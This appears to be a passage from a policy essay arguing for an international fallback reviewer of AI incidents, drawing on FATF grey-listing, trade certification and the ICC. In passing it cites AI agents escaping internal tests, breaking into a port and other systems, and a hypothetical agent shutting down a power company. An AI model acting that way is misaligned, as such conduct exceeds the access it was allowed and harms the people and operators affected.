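4. They draft a report, take comments from outside reviewers and meet the government to settle disagreements.
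5. At least 27 weeks after the visit, FATF's members discuss the report and decide on its final wording.

This takes at least a year. A country that does badly usually gets another year to improve before the members decide whether to list it.

Countries on the grey list have promised to fix serious weaknesses within agreed timeframes (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). The black list is for those that have made too little progress or will not cooperate. FATF updates both lists three times a year. In June 2026, it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia. In October, it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, but warned Vietnam about its slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

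Grey-listing restricts transactions only when national regulators or banks act on it. After the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank may then question customers in a listed country more closely, or drop them because the checks cost more than the business is worth.

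### What a listing costs

The damage from listing is hard to measure because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and weak institutions also put investors off. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing ones, to try to separate the effect of listing from that of weak institutions.

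The study started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. It used lasso, a machine learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, first to pick the variables that best predicted capital inflows and then to pick those that best predicted a listing. An ordinary regression with both sets of controls then estimated how inflows differed in the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it.

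Inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% or more. The estimate was smaller, at 4.8%, when Kida and Paetzold looked only one quarter either side of the listing, and larger, at 8.2%, when they looked four quarters either side. But they had few listings to study, as only 28 of the 81 countries with enough data had been on the list, and listing periods made up about 0.7% of the observations.

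Lagarda and Verastegui used data on 45 listed countries and found a smaller fall in investment, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision, which is hard to explain by a gradual loss of confidence in the economy. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost investment after FATF removed them from the list. For a country with an annual GDP of US$400 billion, the older estimate implies US$7.6 billion less investment in a quarter, and the newer one US$1.3 billion to US$2.6 billion. The newer estimate is more believable, partly because several earlier studies found little or no effect.

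Neither study shows that listing reduces money laundering. Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that governments respond. They report that the share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Much of that improvement may be in laws rather than enforcement.

A grey list for AI would probably least affect the home states that matter most. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses from grey-listing were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. FATF is also gentler with large powers. In 2016, its evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but FATF did not list it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put it on the black list. The pressure would be greater on a smaller country that wanted to attract data centres. The United Arab Emirates, for example, worked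 hard to get off the grey list between 2022 and 2024.

AI also has no close equivalent to the international banks that reduce their business with countries the FATF lists. Cloud providers and insurers might respond similarly to an AI list, but only if regulators made it risky for them to ignore it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The plan by Trager and colleagues to certify countries would use trade to create that pressure. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check that each country's regulator had adopted them and could enforce them. As one possible standard, each country would have to license:

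- any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold
- companies that train models with large amounts of computing power
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips

The import ban would cover any goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and members could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. For states that could not afford a capable regulator, the organisation would offer to monitor companies itself, while the state kept the power to punish them.

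International agreements often fail because each government hopes another will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

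Aviation already works in a similar way. Alongside ICAO's audits, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The downgrade gave the airlines a strong reason to press their government to fix the problem. In shipping, ports can detain or refuse vessels from countries that fail to meet international standards.

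Trade law would limit such bans but not necessarily forbid them. In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the ban in 1998 because the United States had applied it rigidly and treated countries unequally. In 2001, they accepted a revised version that recognised other countries' comparable programmes. An AI ban would have to be similarly flexible, and the members would need to offer the excluded country a fair chance to qualify.

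The certificate would also need a link to individual incidents. A finding that A had ignored the port incident could trigger a new audit of A's regulator. A would lose the certificate only if the audit found the regulator unable or unwilling to do its job, because withdrawing a certificate over one neglected break-in would be excessive.

The import ban is less practical now than it was in 2023, when a customs officer might have had some chance of identifying goods made with a particular country's AI. In 2026, people almost everywhere use American models to write software and design products, so banning everything made with those models would come close to banning trade. A rule covering only AI models and services would be easier to enforce.

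### What has become of the idea

No group of states has set up the organisation, but parts of the proposal have reappeared elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) develops the export side by proposing a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would deny the most advanced AI chips to countries outside the agreement and refuse to use their own chips for excessively risky training. The United States and its allies would begin by giving each chip a unique identity and recording who owned it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing a treaty body that could order a developer to pause a training run.

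International proposals to control computing power are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey. They rely on tools such as meters built into chips, which do not yet work well enough for governments to depend on.

Certification of AI systems has advanced a little further. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to check whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which supports such schemes, concedes that a label has little effect unless buyers or regulators act on it. A label for a country would also have little effect unless others acted on it.

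The World Internet Conference already grades the governments of 24 countries on some of the abilities a certifier would examine. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include joint investigations with other countries, decisions about foreign AI providers, and reviews of AI services sold across borders. But a bad grade has no consequences, and American officials are unlikely to accept the grades as neutral because the conference is based in China.

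### The American and Chinese positions

The United States has repeatedly and publicly rejected new international institutions for AI. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes his alternative, "innovation sovereignty", in which free-market economies would work together on new technology instead of each trying to build everything at home.

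President Trump went further in September and called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that worries about losing control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure, and he offered to let allies "share in the benefits of this technology" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

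The United States still accepts some cooperation, and agreed to an incident channel with China in the same week. It also belongs to FATF and has spent decades pressing other countries to meet FATF's standards. American governments have often accepted international review when they had a large say in the rules and other countries bore most of the consequences.

China's public statements are much more favorable to international governance. At the Security Council, China called for shared global governance of AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

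China could support oversight in general and still refuse to let outsiders judge its own regulators. It had joined the treaty under which an arbitral tribunal ruled against its South China Sea claims in 2016, but it refused to take part in the case and rejected the ruling. A UN framework would also suit China because enforcement would probably fall to the Security Council, where it has a veto.

### Middle powers and developers

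Governments without leading developers have more to gain from a reviewer, but they disagree about how much to ask for. Germany, Canada, Australia and others supported the September call for states to consider a new institution. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), though Britain, France and Japan signed the more cautious Paris Declaration in November.

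Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants a single set of global safety standards. Mark Carney of Canada called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" in November (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). G20 negotiations would at least include the United States and China, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

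The leading developers want common rules but differ on who should run them:

- **Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind** proposed an American-led standards body in July, modelled on the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street brokers. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that it would vet models before release and could coordinate a slowdown.
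- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** told the Security Council that countries should agree on how to measure capabilities and assess risks. He also argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
- **Dario Amodei of Anthropic** suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as Xinhua reported.

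Hassabis's body would strengthen national oversight in the United States, leaving less for a fallback reviewer to do. It would not help a foreign government that thought the body had been lenient with its own funders. Washington and Beijing are more likely to accept Amodei's approach, but a ban on biological weapons would not cover an accidental break-in at a statistics agency.

Developers have a selfish reason to support a reviewer. After the Grok scandal, at least ten authorities took separate action, each with its own questions. A company might prefer to give its logs to one competent team whose findings all the authorities would accept. A home state has a similar reason, because it may itself be harmed by another country's AI. If an AI agent from a Chinese developer shut down an American power company, the US government would want more from China than a message through the incident channel.

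Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. That seems right for a treaty with real powers. But in a crisis, governments adopt whatever plan is ready, so those that want a fallback reviewer would have to draft its rules beforehand.

### What the United States has done to the Criminal Court

A powerful country can do a lot of damage to an institution it has not joined, as the United States has done to the ICC. In February 2025, Trump authorised sanctions on people involved in the court's investigations of Americans and of allies such as Israel, which is not a member either. By the end of that year, his administration had sanctioned eight ICC judges and three ICC prosecutors, including two judges in December, days after they had joined a majority that ruled against Israel.

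The sanctions freeze any assets the officials have in the United States and stop Americans from doing business with them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the court, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The court also decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

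The ICC has kept working despite the sanctions. In March 2025, the Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte on an ICC warrant and sent him to The Hague. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine slightly limited the sanctions by blocking the US government from punishing two American human rights advocates for helping the ICC, because this probably violated their right to free speech.

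American sanctions like those on the ICC would hurt an AI reviewer more. The ICC can collect testimony in Libya or the Philippines without help from American companies, but an AI reviewer would need logs from those companies and might process them on American cloud services. If Washington sanctioned the reviewers, OpenAI or Anthropic could break American law by giving them evidence, even if the companies had agreed to provide it. The reviewer could avoid American cloud services by running its own computers in a friendly country, but it would have no substitute for the companies' logs.

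The United States might react less harshly to a body that published findings and did not arrest anyone. The United States also helps international investigators when their target is a rival, as when American authorities arranged ICAO's interview with the Belarusian controller. A reviewer would take a much larger risk by starting with an American company than by investigating a few other companies first.

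### Sovereignty, politics and secrets

Sovereignty is a weaker objection to fallback review than to most international bodies, since a government can keep the reviewer out by reviewing incidents properly itself. But it would still have to let outsiders decide whether it had done so. States often want a way out of such commitments. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting countries leave a treaty that limits AI training after four months' notice. Most of the 86 agreements examined in an earlier study require longer notice.

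A fallback treaty with a short notice period for withdrawal would let a home state leave soon after an embarrassing incident. The Rome Statute guards against this by delaying withdrawal until a year after notice and holding the state to duties that arose while it was a member. The Philippines left in 2019, but the case against Duterte could go ahead because it concerned killings before the country left.

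Governments can misuse even technical bodies for political ends. In 2021, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, reportedly told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on FATF's grey list. Pakistan had weaknesses, so the listing may still have been correct, but his remark let Pakistan dismiss it as a political attack. Opening reviews automatically after a missed deadline would reduce this problem, because governments would not vote on whether to start one.

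Trager and colleagues would keep developers' secrets from rival states by leaving companies to their home regulators. That cannot work for a fallback reviewer, which is needed only when the home regulator has not done enough. Their account of how the IAEA protected governments' intelligence is more helpful. The agency began using this intelligence after inspectors discovered secret nuclear sites in Iraq. It restricted access to a few staff and held private briefings with its director general. A small team working on the developer's premises under similar rules could probably protect most secrets. The United States would still have to trust the team's members, and might insist on a say in choosing them.

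### Fewer reports and slower answers

Companies may search less thoroughly for incidents if finding one could start an international review. OpenAI spent heavily on searching its old runs and then faced parliamentary questions, a possible criminal investigation and headlines around the world. A company that never searched would have avoided all of that.

A government's inaction, not the company's report, should therefore trigger international review. A developer that reported promptly to a working regulator would then seldom face that review. Companies would also have to lose more by concealing an incident than by disclosing it, and California's small fines do not ensure this. Neither measure would entirely remove the incentive to conceal, because any report creates evidence that plaintiffs can use.

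Delay is a harder objection to answer, because a review that starts after a national process has failed will often examine a model that the developer has already replaced. FATF takes at least a year to evaluate a country, and ICAO took almost 14 months to resolve the Ryanair case. The body could send warnings and orders to preserve evidence at once, and postpone only its judgement of the government. That would protect other potential victims, but it would not satisfy an affected state that wanted to know within weeks whether its systems were safe.

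### Three ways to get consent

Without the United States or China, a universal treaty would cover many victims but few frontier developers. American ratification would normally need 67 of the Senate's 100 votes, which is hard to imagine under current policy. Even if both countries joined, other members could do little to force them to comply. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would comply with an AI treaty.

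A group of willing states could start much sooner. FATF began with 16 members and grew without ever needing a treaty. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan are together a market that no large developer would want to lose. They could agree to share evidence, accept one another's findings and restrict a company's services if it refused to cooperate with a review. They could not give orders to an American regulator, so their findings about it would be little more than a published opinion.

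Governments could also get consent from developers directly. A licence to sell AI services, or a public contract to supply them, could require the company to preserve its logs and give the reviewer access to them after a serious incident. The condition would have to cover internal tests as well as products, since the Medicare agent was never on sale. The agreement would bind the company regardless of its home state's position on the treaty, unless that state made it illegal to comply. But a company cannot consent on behalf of a government, so the reviewer could establish why an agent escaped but could not require the officials who had ignored the escape to explain why.

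| Incident | Universal treaty | Club of willing states | Developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Yes, if the United States joined | Partly: Australia's evidence, plus pressure on OpenAI through its sales | Yes, if the terms covered internal tests |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes, if the treaty covered incidents within one country | Only if members' users or systems were affected | Yes, on the same condition |
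| Grok images | Yes | Yes, for harm to people in member states | Yes, if both xAI and X agreed |
| Hospital case closed on security grounds | Only if the treaty limited secrecy claims | Partly: the hospital's evidence and warnings to members | The company's records, unless the home state blocked access |
| Port break-in by a state laboratory | Only if the treaty covered government testing | Evidence from the port, but not from the laboratory | No |

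The club and the consent clause would work better together, because each member could put the same clause in its licences. A developer that wanted to sell in Germany would then have to give the reviewer access after an incident in Australia. Poorer countries without a large market, such as Barbados or Kenya, could join and gain the same protection, which they could not get by bargaining with a developer on their own.
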